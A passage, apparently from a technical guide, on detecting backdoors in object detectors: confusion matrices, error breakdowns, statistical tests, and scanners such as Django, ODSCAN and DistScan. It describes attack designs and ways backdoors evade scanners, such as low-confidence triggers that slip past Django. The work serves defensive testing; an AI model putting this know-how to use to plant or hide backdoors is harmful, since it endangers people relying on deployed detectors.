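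Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference between the datasets. COCO's television class contains only televisions, while VOC's also includes computer monitors and laptops. Fine-tuning therefore changed what the detector had learned about televisions, and the trigger no longer worked well on them. A tester who tried the trigger only on televisions would have concluded that fine-tuning had almost removed the backdoor.

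#### Several target classes

Some recent attacks have many target classes. In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025) trained a detector together with a second network that generates triggers. While the detector is in use, the attacker chooses an effect, such as making it label people as buses. The second network then produces a faint pattern for that effect, which the attacker repeats across the whole image. By their count, the attack has 384 possible effects on VOC and 6,324 on COCO. A matrix made with one of these triggers would show only one effect.

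For triggers that turn one chosen class into another, Lu and colleagues report these average success rates:

| Detector | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 80.6% | 58.0% |
| DETR | 83.0% | 59.6% |
| YOLOv3 | 52.2% | 31.4% |

The averages cover only five of VOC's 20 classes (person, car, bus, bicycle and motorbike), so they include at most 20 of the 380 possible pairs. They don't show whether a rate of 58 percent means that all pairs work moderately well or that some always work and others rarely do. Lu and colleagues mention that their attacks can also disturb classes they weren't meant to affect, especially when the attack involves a common class such as "person". A matrix would show this as smaller changes in other rows.

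Another of their triggers makes the detector label each object as the next class in the dataset's list. They report a success rate of 97.8 percent for Faster R-CNN on VOC, but their published procedure generally counts any object that no longer has a box of its original class as a success, including objects that vanished. A matrix would separate the two outcomes by putting relabelled objects in the next class's column and vanished ones in the "missed" column.

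*DETOUR* includes a similar attack that changes each class to the next one in a cycle. If the test set has equal numbers of each class, every class gains as many labels as it loses, so the detector reports each class about as often as before. A tester who checked only those totals would miss the attack.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, argue that errors spread over several target classes resemble natural mistakes and so are harder to detect. In their tests on ten-class image classifiers, the success rate was 86.7 percent when one trigger sent each class to a different target, compared with 97.4 percent for a single target. Natural mistakes would rarely put so many of each class's objects into one wrong cell, so a confusion matrix made with the right trigger should expose such an attack.

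Weaker versions of the attack would be harder to detect. When the attacker poisoned only 0.2 percent of the training images, the success rate with ten targets fell to 43.8 percent. Wang, Tian and colleagues raised the success rates of such attacks by choosing targets that look very different from the source classes, such as trucks for cats and dogs. This choice probably also makes the attacks easier to detect, because untampered models seldom confuse such different classes.

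### Labels poisoned without a trigger

An attacker can also change the labels of one class in the training data without altering the images. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, calls this label flipping and notes that victims may discover it through abnormal test errors. The resulting errors need no trigger, so they appear in the confusion matrix for clean images.

In the vehicle-sound experiment in *Poisoned Acoustics*, 95.7 percent of trucks were mistaken for cars whether the attacker relabelled 48 trucks or 192. The value in a confusion-matrix cell is therefore a poor guide to how many labels the attacker changed.

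Suppose a road detector is tested on a clean set of 500 lorries and 500 buses. The suspect detector reports 140 lorries as buses and 20 buses as lorries, while the reference model makes 25 and 22 of these mistakes. Lorries and buses look alike, so some confusion in both directions is normal. The 115 extra lorries reported as buses suggest that someone deliberately labelled lorries as buses in the training data, though careless labelling could have the same effect.

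This check works only if the test labels are correct. If the supplier took the test images from the same poisoned collection, some lorries in the test set will also be labelled "bus", and the detector's wrong answers for them will appear as correct in the matrix. Someone should check the labels for the suspected pair by eye.

Backdoors that need a trigger can also leave traces on clean images. The three detectors that Gu and colleagues trained to mislabel stop signs had average clean accuracies of 87.1 to 90.2 percent, close to the untampered detector's 90.0 percent. But their accuracy on speed-limit signs, the target class, was 3.6 to 12.0 points lower than the untampered detector's. Each detector was trained only once, so some of this difference may be chance. A full confusion matrix would show which classes the detectors assigned to the speed-limit signs they got wrong.

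### Ordinary causes of large cells

Large counts in the confusion matrix often have causes other than an attack, most obviously that the two classes are similar. *Seeing without Looking* separates confusion within COCO's broad groups, such as vehicles, from confusion between them. A car reported as a person is more suspicious than a car reported as a lorry, but an attacker can choose a similar pair to draw less suspicion.

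False detections of a common class can look like an attack with one target. *One-Shot Instance Segmentation* (2018) calculated a confusion matrix for COCO's 80 classes and found that the classes its model most often detected falsely included people, cars and other common ones. That model searches for objects similar to an example picture, so its error rates don't carry over to ordinary detectors. Still, if a detector mistakes many other classes for people on clean images, that is weak evidence of a backdoor.

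The background row is rarely empty. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) found that false detections of background clutter remained common even as detectors made fewer errors of other kinds. To check for a suspected generation attack, the tester therefore needs to compare the background row with one from the same scenes without the trigger.

Wrong test labels also create apparent confusion between classes. If 9 of 300 signs labelled "stop sign" are really speed-limit signs, a perfect detector puts 3 percent of the stop-sign row in the speed-limit cell. This error appears with either patch, so subtracting the control matrix removes it. The subtraction also removes most confusion caused by similar or common classes. Tests on clean images have no control patch, so the tester relies on the reference model alone.

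Percentages for rare classes are unreliable even after subtraction. If a test set has 12 wheelchairs and the detector reports three of them as bicycles, the cell shows 25 percent, and one more mistake would raise it to 33 percent. Printing the raw counts beside the percentages lets readers see which percentages are based on only a few objects.

Subtracting the reference model's change can also hide a real problem. If both detectors learned from the same poisoned photographs, both may have the backdoor, which would make the difference close to zero. The same applies to the shortcuts that Reese and colleagues found models learn from ordinary data, without an attacker. The tester should therefore report the suspect detector's own change as well as the difference.

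### Breakdowns by type of error

Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, offer a shorter summary. Their software sorts a detector's errors into six types, whatever the classes involved:

| Error type | Definition at the default thresholds | Attack that could increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | IoU of at least 0.5 with an object of another class | Misclassification |
| Localisation | Correct class, but IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Box displacement |
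| Both | Another class, and IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 | Misclassification with poorly placed boxes |
| Duplicate | Correct class and position, but a more confident box already matched the object | Scene-level flood |
| Background | IoU of at most 0.1 with every object | Generation |
| Missed | An undetected object that no classification or localisation error explains | Disappearance |

By these definitions, the road detector's output on the 300 stop signs with yellow squares contains 240 classification errors and 15 missed objects. With grey squares, it contains 3 classification errors and 18 missed objects, so the tester can see that the trigger causes misclassification. The 90 signs with two labels don't complicate the count, because each wrong box counts as a classification error even when a correct box is also present. But the totals don't show which classes were confused, and a detector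 that reported 240 lorries as buses would have the same number of classification errors.

TIDE's main output is also a change in mAP. For each error type, TIDE corrects or removes the errors and calculates how much mAP would rise. Averaging over classes again dilutes the result. Correcting the confusion between one source class and one target class changes the AP of only those two classes, so with 80 classes it can raise mAP by at most 2.5 points. For a security test, the number of errors of each type is more useful.

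TIDE corrects each error type separately, always starting from the original output. COCO's own analysis tool corrects them one after another and keeps the earlier corrections. Bolya and colleagues showed that the order then strongly affects how important each type seems. When they corrected background errors before classification errors rather than after, background errors seemed far less important, although the detector's output was the same. A tester who uses the COCO tool could therefore misjudge which effect a trigger has.

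If a trigger shrinks a car's box until its IoU is 0.3, the confusion matrix records a missed car and a false car on the background, while TIDE records one localisation error. TIDE does not help with TrojAI's localization attacks, which leave no overlap between the predicted and true boxes. A rise in localisation errors also does not prove that the trigger moves boxes. *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) traced missed objects through the inner stages of detectors and found that TIDE's localisation errors mostly came from classification failures. The detector may have produced a well-placed box but scored it too low, so the tester should check the boxes below the confidence threshold before deciding which effect the trigger has.

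## How many test objects are needed and when a difference counts

The stop-sign backdoor is obvious without statistics because the yellow square changed the result on most of the signs. Weaker effects are harder to judge, such as the three warning signs out of 50 that the detector reported as speed-limit signs only with the yellow square. The tester can calculate how many objects to collect before the test, and afterwards whether a difference is too large to attribute to chance.

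### Enough objects to see one success

If a trigger works on a share p of objects, the chance that it works on none of n tested objects is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a trigger that works 5 percent of the time, 59 objects bring this chance down to 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. The tester then has a 95 percent chance of seeing the attack succeed at least once. Rarer effects require many more objects:

| True success rate of the attack | Triggered objects for a 95% chance of at least one success |
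|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives a bound when the attack never succeeds. If the trigger works on none of 300 signs, the upper 95 percent confidence bound on its success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99 percent. A common approximation is three divided by the number of objects. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. A single success among the 300 signs would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

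The bound applies only to the trigger and conditions in the test. Three hundred daylight photographs of signs with a yellow square give no bound for signs at night or for a red square. The calculation also assumes that the test signs are a random sample of those the product will process, which is rarely true when a tester picks the photographs by hand.

A single error with the trigger is weak evidence of an attack if the detector also makes that error without the trigger. The road detector missed 18 of the 300 stop signs with the grey square, so the tester has to compare how often it misses signs with the grey square and with the trigger patch.

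### Comparing the trigger and the control patch

Because each sign appears with both squares, the tester can check which signs changed. Counting every sign with at least one speed-limit box, as the ASR does, gives this table:

| Stop signs (invented) | Speed-limit box with the grey square | No speed-limit box with the grey square |
|---|---|---|
| Speed-limit box with the yellow square | 2 | 238 |
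| No speed-limit box with the yellow square | 1 | 59 |

McNemar's exact test uses only the signs on which the two patches gave different results. There are 239 of these, and 238 have a speed-limit box only with the yellow square. If the patches had the same effect, each of these signs would be equally likely to have the box with either patch alone. The p-value is therefore the probability that 239 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 238 to 1 in either direction. It is 2 × (1 + 239) / 2²³⁹, or about 5 × 10⁻⁷⁰, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

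Pairing matters more when the effect is small. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 300 pedestrians with the trigger and 18 of the same 300 with the control patch. A test that treats these as two separate groups gives a p-value of about 0.1, which is weak evidence. But if 16 pedestrians are missed in both versions, then 14 are missed only with the trigger and 2 only with the control patch, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.004. The 16 were probably hard to detect anyway, and the paired test ignores them.

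The three warning signs split 3 to 0, which gives a p-value of 0.25. That is no evidence of a backdoor, even without correcting for the number of comparisons.

### Testing many pairs of classes

Comparing every pair of classes takes 90 tests for the road detector's ten classes and 6,320 for COCO's 80. With a p-value threshold of 0.05 for each pair, a harmless trigger could produce four or five false alarms for the road detector and about 300 for COCO. The real number would usually be lower because many pairs have no errors.

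The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 90 pairs, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05 / 90, or 0.00056. A split of 8 to 1 has a p-value of 0.039, which would pass if it were the only comparison but fails here. A split of 16 to 1 has a p-value of 0.00027 and passes. With COCO's 6,320 pairs, the threshold is 0.0000079, and the split has to be at least 18 to 0 or 22 to 1.

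This raises the number of objects the tester needs. Under the 90-pair threshold, the smallest one-sided split that passes is 12 to 0. If the trigger changes 5 percent of objects, the tester needs about 360 objects for a 95 percent chance of seeing 12 changes, compared with 59 for seeing one. The road detector's test set has only 50 objects in each class other than stop signs, so the trigger would have to change at least 24 percent of the objects in one of those classes for the difference to pass the threshold.

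Bonferroni keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5 percent. False-discovery control is less strict and aims to keep false alarms to 5 percent of the flagged pairs, on average. The usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/90, the second with 0.05 × 2/90, and so on. It then flags every pair up to the last one that passes. Here it is applied to the five smallest p-values in another invented test:

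| Split | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | below 0.000001 | 0.00056 | 0.00056 |
| 16 to 1 | 0.00027 | 0.00056 | 0.0011 |
| 11 to 0 | 0.00098 | 0.00056 | 0.0017 |
| 10 to 0 | 0.0020 | 0.00056 | 0.0022 |
| 8 to 1 | 0.039 | 0.00056 | 0.0028 |

Bonferroni correction flags two pairs, and false-discovery control flags four. The guarantee of false-discovery control is only approximate here because it assumes that the comparisons are independent or positively correlated, whereas an object counted in one cell of a confusion matrix row can't be counted in another cell of that row.

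If the tester can take more photographs, a confirmation set is better than either correction alone. The tester uses the first set only to choose suspicious pairs, then tests those pairs on new objects. Suppose the 8-to-1 split came from 50 lorries. If the tester photographs 200 more and the true effect is only 5 percent, about 10 should change. A 10-to-0 split would be convincing for a single preselected pair, even if it were one of five selected pairs, each tested at a threshold of 0.01. The new photographs also give a fairer estimate of the success rate, since the largest of 90 changes in the first set was probably partly due to luck.

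Missing a backdoor is usually worse than having to take extra photographs, so it makes sense to screen with false-discovery control and confirm on new objects. Bonferroni correction is safer when no new objects are available and the report will accuse a supplier.

### Several objects in one image

The calculations so far treat each object as independent evidence. Objects in the same photograph share the light, the weather and the camera, so a trigger that works on one is more likely to work on the others. The same is true when a photograph of twelve cars is copied twelve times, with the trigger on a different car in each copy.

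A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent objects is the number of objects divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of test objects per image and r is the correlation between their results. With five objects per image and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, so 300 objects count as about 167 independent ones. If the trigger works on none of them, the upper bound on its success rate is about 1.8 percent instead of 1 percent. COCO images have 7.33 labelled objects on average, according to *VizWiz-FewShot* (2022). With that many test objects per image and the same correlation, 300 objects would count as about 132. Frames from one video are even more alike than objects in one image.

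The correlation is rarely known in advance, but resampling whole images, a form of the bootstrap, takes it into account automatically. The organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenges used this method to compare detectors (as Everingham, Eslami and colleagues (2013) describe in *Assessing the Significance of Performance Differences on the PASCAL VOC Challenges*). For a backdoor test, the steps are:

1. From the test set's n original photographs, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
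2. For each photograph drawn, include all its objects, all its patched versions and the output of both detectors.
3. Recalculate the result of interest, such as the ASR with the trigger minus the ASR with the control patch.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and sort the results. The middle 95 percent of them form the confidence interval.

Each stop sign is in its own photograph, so grouping makes no difference for them. The yellow square raises the ASR by 79 points compared with the grey one, with an interval of about 74 to 84 points.

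The same procedure works for AP, even though the tester cannot calculate AP image by image. The tester can also use the procedure to compare the suspect detector's change with the reference model's. Everingham and colleagues recommend calculating the difference within each resample rather than checking whether two separate intervals overlap. Resamples with harder images lower both scores, so the intervals can overlap even if one detector does better in every resample.

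*SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images with text, drew 5,000 resamples of whole images, keeping every caption, region and altered version with its image. It warns that the bootstrap function in SciPy, a widely used Python library, cannot detect this grouping from a flat list of results, even with the option for paired data switched on. A tester who passes the function a plain list of objects will usually get a confidence interval that is too narrow.

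McNemar's test also assumes that the objects are independent. The simplest fix is to pick one triggered object at random from each photograph. To use all the objects, the tester can randomly swap the "trigger" and "control" labels for whole photographs thousands of times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

Resampling fails when the attack never succeeds, because every resample also has zero successes and the interval runs from 0 to 0 percent, however few photographs there are. The tester should instead use the binomial bound with the reduced number of objects.

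### Variation between training runs

Confidence intervals computed by resampling images do not account for randomness in training. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) points out that such intervals assume the tested system is exactly the one that will be deployed. That assumption suits the suspect detector, because the customer will use that particular model. But the reference model represents all the untampered detectors that someone could have trained, and a different random seed would have produced a different reference model.

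The size of this variation is hard to guess, so a tester should measure it for the same design as the suspect detector. *Do Generative Metrics Predict YOLO Performance?* (2026) trained a detector for one COCO class, potted plants, with three seeds, and the mAP had a standard deviation of 0.19 points. *LUMA* (2026) retrained several models that outline objects and background regions in COCO images. On a 100-point quality score, the standard deviation was between 0.13 and 0.15 points for most of the models, but 0.89 for one. Averaging over models, *LUMA* estimates that two runs of the same model differ by more than 0.8 points only about 5 percent of the time. For the model with the largest standard deviation, that limit would be about 2.5 points.

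Unusual runs also turn up more often than a small standard deviation might suggest. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, tried up to 10,000 seeds on a small image-classification dataset and found that seeds that did much better or worse than average were surprisingly easy to find. Detectors trained on very few examples can vary far more. In *Frustratingly Simple Few-Shot Object Detection* (2020), when the detector had one example of each new class, its AP at an IoU of 0.5 averaged about 15 points lower over 40 runs than in the first run. Those runs used different training examples, so the gap reflects the choice of examples as well as the seed.

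Several reference models show how far untampered detectors differ from one another. If their results roughly follow a normal distribution, the tester can calculate how far from their average another untampered detector would fall only 5 percent of the time:

| Number of reference models | Limit, in standard deviations from their average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 2.1 |

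With three reference models the limit is very wide, because three results give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Suppose the yellow square raises the share of stop signs reported as speed-limit signs by 0.3, 1.0 and 1.7 points in three reference models. The average is 1.0 and the standard deviation 0.7, so the limit is about 4.5 points. The suspect detector's change of 72.3 points is so far above this that the wide limit doesn't matter for the stop signs. But a backdoor that worked on 4 percent of signs would fall within the limit, and the tester would need more reference models to tell it from normal variation.

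A tester who has the training data can also train several detectors with a suspicious batch of images and several without it, but a small number of runs limits this comparison too. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) compared training sets with four seeds each, and notes that a two-sided sign test cannot reach a p-value of 0.05 even if all four seeds favour the same set. The lowest possible p-value with four seeds is 0.125, and getting below 0.05 takes at least six.

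A test that uses the size of the differences can do better, but only if the differences are consistent. In *Train, Test, Re-evaluate* (2026), a study of hand detectors with three seeds per experiment, one change in training raised mAP@0.5 by 8.7 points. The average difference was 2.06 times the standard deviation of the differences, which gives a t-statistic of 3.6, below the 4.3 needed for significance with three pairs. Another change raised the stricter COCO-style mAP by only 1.7 points but was significant, because the gain was nearly the same for all three seeds.

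### Rare classes

COCO's 2017 validation set has 36,781 labelled objects, according to *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO* (2024), but some classes have very few. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 9 toasters and 11 hair driers in the original labels. Its re-check of the labels changed those counts to 13 toasters and 7 hair driers.

| Class and labels | Objects | Chance of seeing an attack that works 5% of the time | Upper 95% bound if it never works |
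|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster, original | 9 | 37% | 28% |
| Toaster, re-checked | 13 | 49% | 21% |
| Hair drier, original | 11 | 43% | 24% |
| Hair drier, re-checked | 7 | 30% | 35% |

These figures optimistically assume that every object is large enough to carry the trigger. Even so, a test on this set could not confirm even a perfect attack on toasters without new images. If a trigger made the detector report all nine toasters as the same wrong class and the control patch changed none, the p-value would be 0.004, far above the Bonferroni threshold for COCO's 6,320 class pairs.

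More real photographs are the best solution. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) collects test images for COCO's classes from two other collections, one of which, ObjectNet, has both toasters and hair driers. The tester still has to check that the classes mean the same thing, since the mapping to ObjectNet treats coffee tables as dining tables and briefcases as suitcases. A detector that learned what suitcases look like might miss a briefcase even if nobody had tampered with it.

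Pasting cut-out objects into new scenes is easier but less convincing, because detectors also use an object's surroundings. *Analysing object detectors from the perspective of co-occurring object categories* (2018) showed this by masking other objects in COCO images. When it masked the people, a YOLO detector's AP for snowboards fell to 60 percent of its original value. A detector might therefore miss a toaster on a motorway with or without a trigger. The tester should paste toasters into kitchens and check that the detector finds them without the trigger. Pasting each of nine toasters into 100 kitchens still tests only nine toasters, so the tester should resample by toaster as well as by kitchen.

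Sometimes neither option is practical, and the tester should then report the class as "not tested". To avoid making this decision after seeing the results, the tester should set in advance the smallest effect that matters to the product and the number of objects needed to find it. If an attack that works on 5 percent of objects would matter, a class with fewer than 59 independent objects is "not tested" unless the test finds a clear failure. The road detector's nine other classes have 50 objects each, so each class needs nine more photographs.

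For classes with enough objects, the tester judges the detector by the confidence interval for the extra errors caused by the trigger. The detector fails if the whole interval is above the 5 percent limit, and passes for that trigger and those conditions if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the limit, the result is inconclusive and the tester needs more objects. A p-value alone can't distinguish these cases, because with 20,000 objects even a harmless difference of half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

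## Examining a model when the trigger is unknown

The tests described so far need a trigger, or at least a suspicious sticker, to put on the images. A tester who has only the model can search for a pattern that makes the detector fail, or look for traces of a backdoor in the detector's output on clean images. Programs that do this, called scanners, give the whole model a score, and the tester has to decide how high a score justifies rejecting the model.

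### Why random patches are a weak test

Suppose nobody had found the yellow sticky note, and the tester of the road detector tried every black-and-white pattern on a four-by-four grid of tiles. There are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such patterns. Trying each on ten stop signs, at three sizes and four positions, takes 7.9 million runs, or nine days at ten images per second. Covering all ten classes takes three months. With eight colours per tile instead of two, there are about 280 trillion patterns.

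A tester who tries a pattern very close to the trigger may still see nothing unusual. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODSCAN* that an attacker can train a detector to ignore patches that merely resemble the trigger.

Random patches are still useful for choosing where to search. Poisoning brings the source and target classes closer together inside the model, so an arbitrary patch on a stop sign may slightly raise its score for "speed-limit sign", even if the detector still labels the sign correctly. But patches can have similar effects on untampered detectors, so a raised score alone cannot show that a model has a backdoor.

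### Searching with gradients

Trigger inversion searches for a trigger by optimisation instead of random guessing. A detector's raw scores change smoothly with the pixel values, so software can calculate how to adjust each pixel slightly to raise a chosen class's score. It starts with an arbitrary patch, adjusts the pixels, and repeats until the patch works or time runs out.

The usual method comes from image classifiers and adjusts a pattern p and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original image x and 1 replaces it with the pattern:

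patched image = (1 − m) × x + m × p

The software then looks for the m and p that minimise

average of L(patched image, target class) + β × (sum of all mask values)

L is the cross-entropy loss, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the target class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and 0.01 gives 4.6. The second term, weighted by β, penalises large patches, because a big picture of a speed-limit sign would fool any detector. Neural Cleanse, an early scanner for classifiers, ran this search for each possible target class and flagged the model if one class needed an unusually small patch.

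The search is much harder for detectors than for classifiers. Confidence thresholds and NMS keep or delete whole boxes, which gives the optimiser no gradient to follow, so scanners work on the raw candidate boxes. The tester also doesn't know the source class, the target class, where to put the patch or which boxes should change. An image of 300 by 300 pixels has about two billion possible boxes. Cheng, Shen and colleagues report that scanners adapted from those for classifiers took 50 hours per model on average.

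Treating the background as another class simplifies the search for a backdoor. A disappearance attack then changes an object's class to background, and a generation attack changes background to the target class. If a trigger moves a box, one candidate box changes from object to background and another changes from background to object. One search method can therefore look for all these effects. The search also doesn't need to consider two billion boxes, because SSD, a single-pass detector, has 8,732 candidate boxes for an image of this size, and one of them is usually close to any place of interest.

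### Django and the boxes that change

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) showed in *Django* why the classifier method fails even when the source and target classes are known. They put the real trigger on an object in an image, ran a poisoned detector on it, and examined the 84 candidate boxes around the object. The target-class probability barely changed in all but about ten of them.

Averaging the loss over all 84 boxes hides this success. If ten boxes give the target class a probability of 0.9 and the other 74 give it 10⁻¹⁰, the average loss is about 20, although the attack works. With a disappearance trigger, the average loss can be very low while the detector still finds the object, because most of the boxes around the object may count as background even without the trigger. In one example, 85 percent did.

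Django therefore gives each box its own weight:

loss for one box = −IoU × w(p) × ln p

Here p is the box's probability for the target class, and the IoU measures the box's overlap with the object. The weight w follows a bell curve whose centre starts at a probability of 0.1, and the optimiser adjusts the curve's centre and width during the search. The search comes to give most weight to boxes close to changing class, and less to boxes that never react or have already changed.

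Before searching, Django also narrows the list of class pairs. It runs clean images of each class through the detector and records the five highest-scoring classes for every candidate box. If another class appears often enough, Django keeps the pair. On COCO models, this reduced the number of pairs from 6,320 to about 93 on average. The correct pair stayed on the list for more than 88 percent of the poisoned models across the datasets, but for the others the search would never have tried it.

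Shen and colleagues tested Django on 168 models from the two object-detection rounds of the TrojAI competition, about half of them poisoned. They report an average ROC-AUC of 0.913. This is the probability that the scanner gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scanners they adapted from classifiers to detectors averaged about 0.59. Django's average scan time ranged from about 4 minutes for DETR to 35 minutes for Faster R-CNN.

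These results cover misclassification and disappearance attacks with a fixed polygon as the trigger and a specific source class. Django also needs full access to the model and ten clean images per class. Shen and colleagues evaded it by training a backdoor to give the wrong class a confidence of only about 0.51. Django missed this backdoor at its usual decision threshold, yet the attack succeeded on every triggered object when the detector's confidence threshold was 0.1 and on 57 percent when it was 0.6. A product with a threshold of 0.5 would still be vulnerable.

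### ODSCAN and its decision rule

ODSCAN, by an overlapping team, searches in four steps:

1. Put random patches on or near objects of each class, and keep the five class pairs for which the wrong class scores highest.
2. Optimise a patch for each pair, using all the candidate boxes near the object. In the team's worked example this takes 20 passes.
3. Continue for another ten passes, weighting each box by its current probability for the target class so that the boxes starting to change dominate.
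4. Test the finished patch on clean images. Flag the model if the patch succeeds on at least 60 percent of them with a target confidence of at least 0.8.

ODSCAN also controls the shape of the patch. An ordinary search often produces scattered pixels, which may not activate a backdoor that responds only to, say, a red triangle. ODSCAN confines the patch to a square, usually 5 to 10 percent as wide as the image, and adjusts eight numbers that define a polygon inside it. A smooth function replaces the polygon's sharp edge, so the optimiser can change the shape gradually.

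The decision rule uses confidence because the success rate does not separate clean detectors from poisoned ones well. The search can find adversarial patches that work more than half the time on a clean detector, while on a poisoned one it may recover the trigger imperfectly and reach only 50 to 70 percent. Cheng, Shen and colleagues observed that patches found on clean models usually produce lower confidence. Adding the confidence rule raised accuracy by just over 8 percent on 24 models, a difference of about two models.

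In the main comparison, ODSCAN caught 95.35 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 5.88 percent of clean ones. The paper's abstract gives the total for all experiments as 694 models, but its introduction gives 594. The percentages in the main comparison fit a smaller set of 129 poisoned and 136 clean models, which together match the size of TrojAI's public training sets. Developers could see which of those models were poisoned while designing their scanners. ODSCAN made no errors on Faster R-CNN models trained on COCO, but wrongly flagged 3 of 16 clean SSD models trained on synthetic traffic signs.

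ODSCAN assumes that the trigger is a small patch close to the object it affects, and needs full access to the model and about 20 clean images per class. Reports conflict on how well it works outside these assumptions. Its developers tested it on the global misclassification attack (GMA) of Chan and colleagues, using ten clean and ten poisoned models for each of three detectors, and report accuracies of 95 to 100 percent. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* reports that ODSCAN classified every GMA model as clean, an accuracy of 50 percent.

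The two tests used different data, with synthetic traffic signs in the first and VOC and COCO photographs in the second. The 2026 paper also says ODSCAN searches only for solid-colour patches, which would explain why it missed chessboards. But the original paper describes optimising the pattern as well as the shape, and shows ODSCAN recovering a picture of a traffic sign when given the correct target class. The two teams may have used different settings or versions of the code. Before relying on a clean result, a tester should plant a few backdoors in detectors like the suspect one and check that the scanner finds them.

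### DistScan and the mix of raw predictions

The 2026 paper's own scanner, DistScan, does not look for a trigger. It relies on the idea that a detector's raw predictions roughly reflect how common each class was in its training data, and that planting a backdoor disturbs this balance even on clean images. The procedure is short:

1. Collect clean images. For YOLOv5, these are whole photographs. For Faster R-CNN, they are crops of single objects resized to a common size, ten per class.
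2. Run the detector and save its predictions before NMS, discarding those with a confidence below 0.0005.
3. Count the remaining predictions for each class and divide by the total.
4. Divide the number of labelled training objects in each class by the total number of training objects.
5. Calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between these two sets of shares, and flag the model if it exceeds a threshold.

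To calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, DistScan first averages the two distributions, P and Q, to get M. The divergence is half of KL(P, M) plus half of KL(Q, M), where KL(P, M) is the sum over all classes of P × log(P / M). With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no class in common.

Suppose a detector's training data has 60 percent cars, 30 percent people and 10 percent signs:

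| Detector (invented) | Cars | People | Signs | Divergence from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 58% | 31% | 11% | 0.0004 |
| Suspect detector | 45% | 25% | 30% | 0.047 |

The suspect detector predicts signs three times as often as expected, which could suggest a backdoor with a sign as its target class. The 2026 paper found that misclassification and generation attacks make the target class more frequent. Disappearance attacks make the affected class less frequent. DistScan can point to classes worth testing, but it doesn't produce a trigger.

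The main experiment used 288 models: 72 clean ones and 216 with one of three scene-level attacks. These were GMA and the SPONGE and BLINDING attacks of Zhang and colleagues. The average accuracy was 96.99 percent. The table also shows module-inconsistency analysis, a method that works only on two-stage detectors:

| Attack and dataset | DistScan, YOLOv5 | DistScan, Faster R-CNN | Module inconsistency, Faster R-CNN |
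|---|---|---|---|
| SPONGE, VOC | 100% | 97.22% | 50% |
| SPONGE, COCO | 100% | 91.67% | 50% |
| BLINDING, VOC | 100% | 100% | 88.89% |
| BLINDING, COCO | 97.22% | 94.44% | 77.78% |
| GMA, VOC | 100% | 91.67% | 86.11% |
| GMA, COCO | 91.67% | 100% | 58.33% |

These figures are probably too optimistic for a real inspection. For every scanner, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the models being evaluated. They apparently did so separately for each attack, because the same 18 clean YOLOv5 models on COCO produced one false alarm in the BLINDING test and none in the other two. A tester who doesn't know which attack to expect, or whether there is one, can't choose thresholds this way.

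The experiment also included only those backdoored models whose mAP@0.5 was above 0.6 on clean images and below 0.05 on triggered ones. Weak attacks and attacks on a single class would not meet the second condition. A further test on VOC, with 360 models in 18 settings, added single-object attacks and two more detectors, YOLOv8 and DETR. DistScan's mean ROC-AUC was 0.87, still better than module inconsistency at 0.73 and ODSCAN at 0.58.

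Small changes to DistScan's procedure can greatly reduce its accuracy. Raising the confidence cut-off from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered the average accuracy for Faster R-CNN on COCO from 95.37 to 67.59 percent. Using whole photographs instead of crops had a similar effect. Since these comparisons used the same models as the main results, someone applying DistScan to a different detector design should first check the settings on clean and deliberately poisoned examples.

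The paper's appendix also validates a threshold set from clean models alone, which is closer to what a customer could do. For example, a tester could train 18 clean reference models and use their highest divergence as the threshold. Another clean model from the same process would have a 1 in 19 chance, or about 5 percent, of exceeding it. This estimate is less reliable if the supplier used different training data or methods.

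DistScan needs the model's raw predictions and the training class counts, but not the model's weights. If the supplier provides the counts, a dishonest supplier could adjust them to match the model's shifted predictions.

### Disagreement between two parts of a detector

Module-inconsistency analysis checks whether parts of the detector produce conflicting outputs. In Faster R-CNN, a region proposal network first suggests areas that may contain an object of any class, and a classification head then decides what each area contains. A backdoor that affects mainly one of these parts may make their outputs disagree. The method averages the disagreement over all proposed areas and flags the model if the average is too high.

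*Towards Robust Object Detection* (2024), which introduced this method, argues that the many parts of two-stage detectors give attackers more places to hide a backdoor. The method depends on that structure, and single-stage detectors such as YOLO have no separate proposal network to compare.

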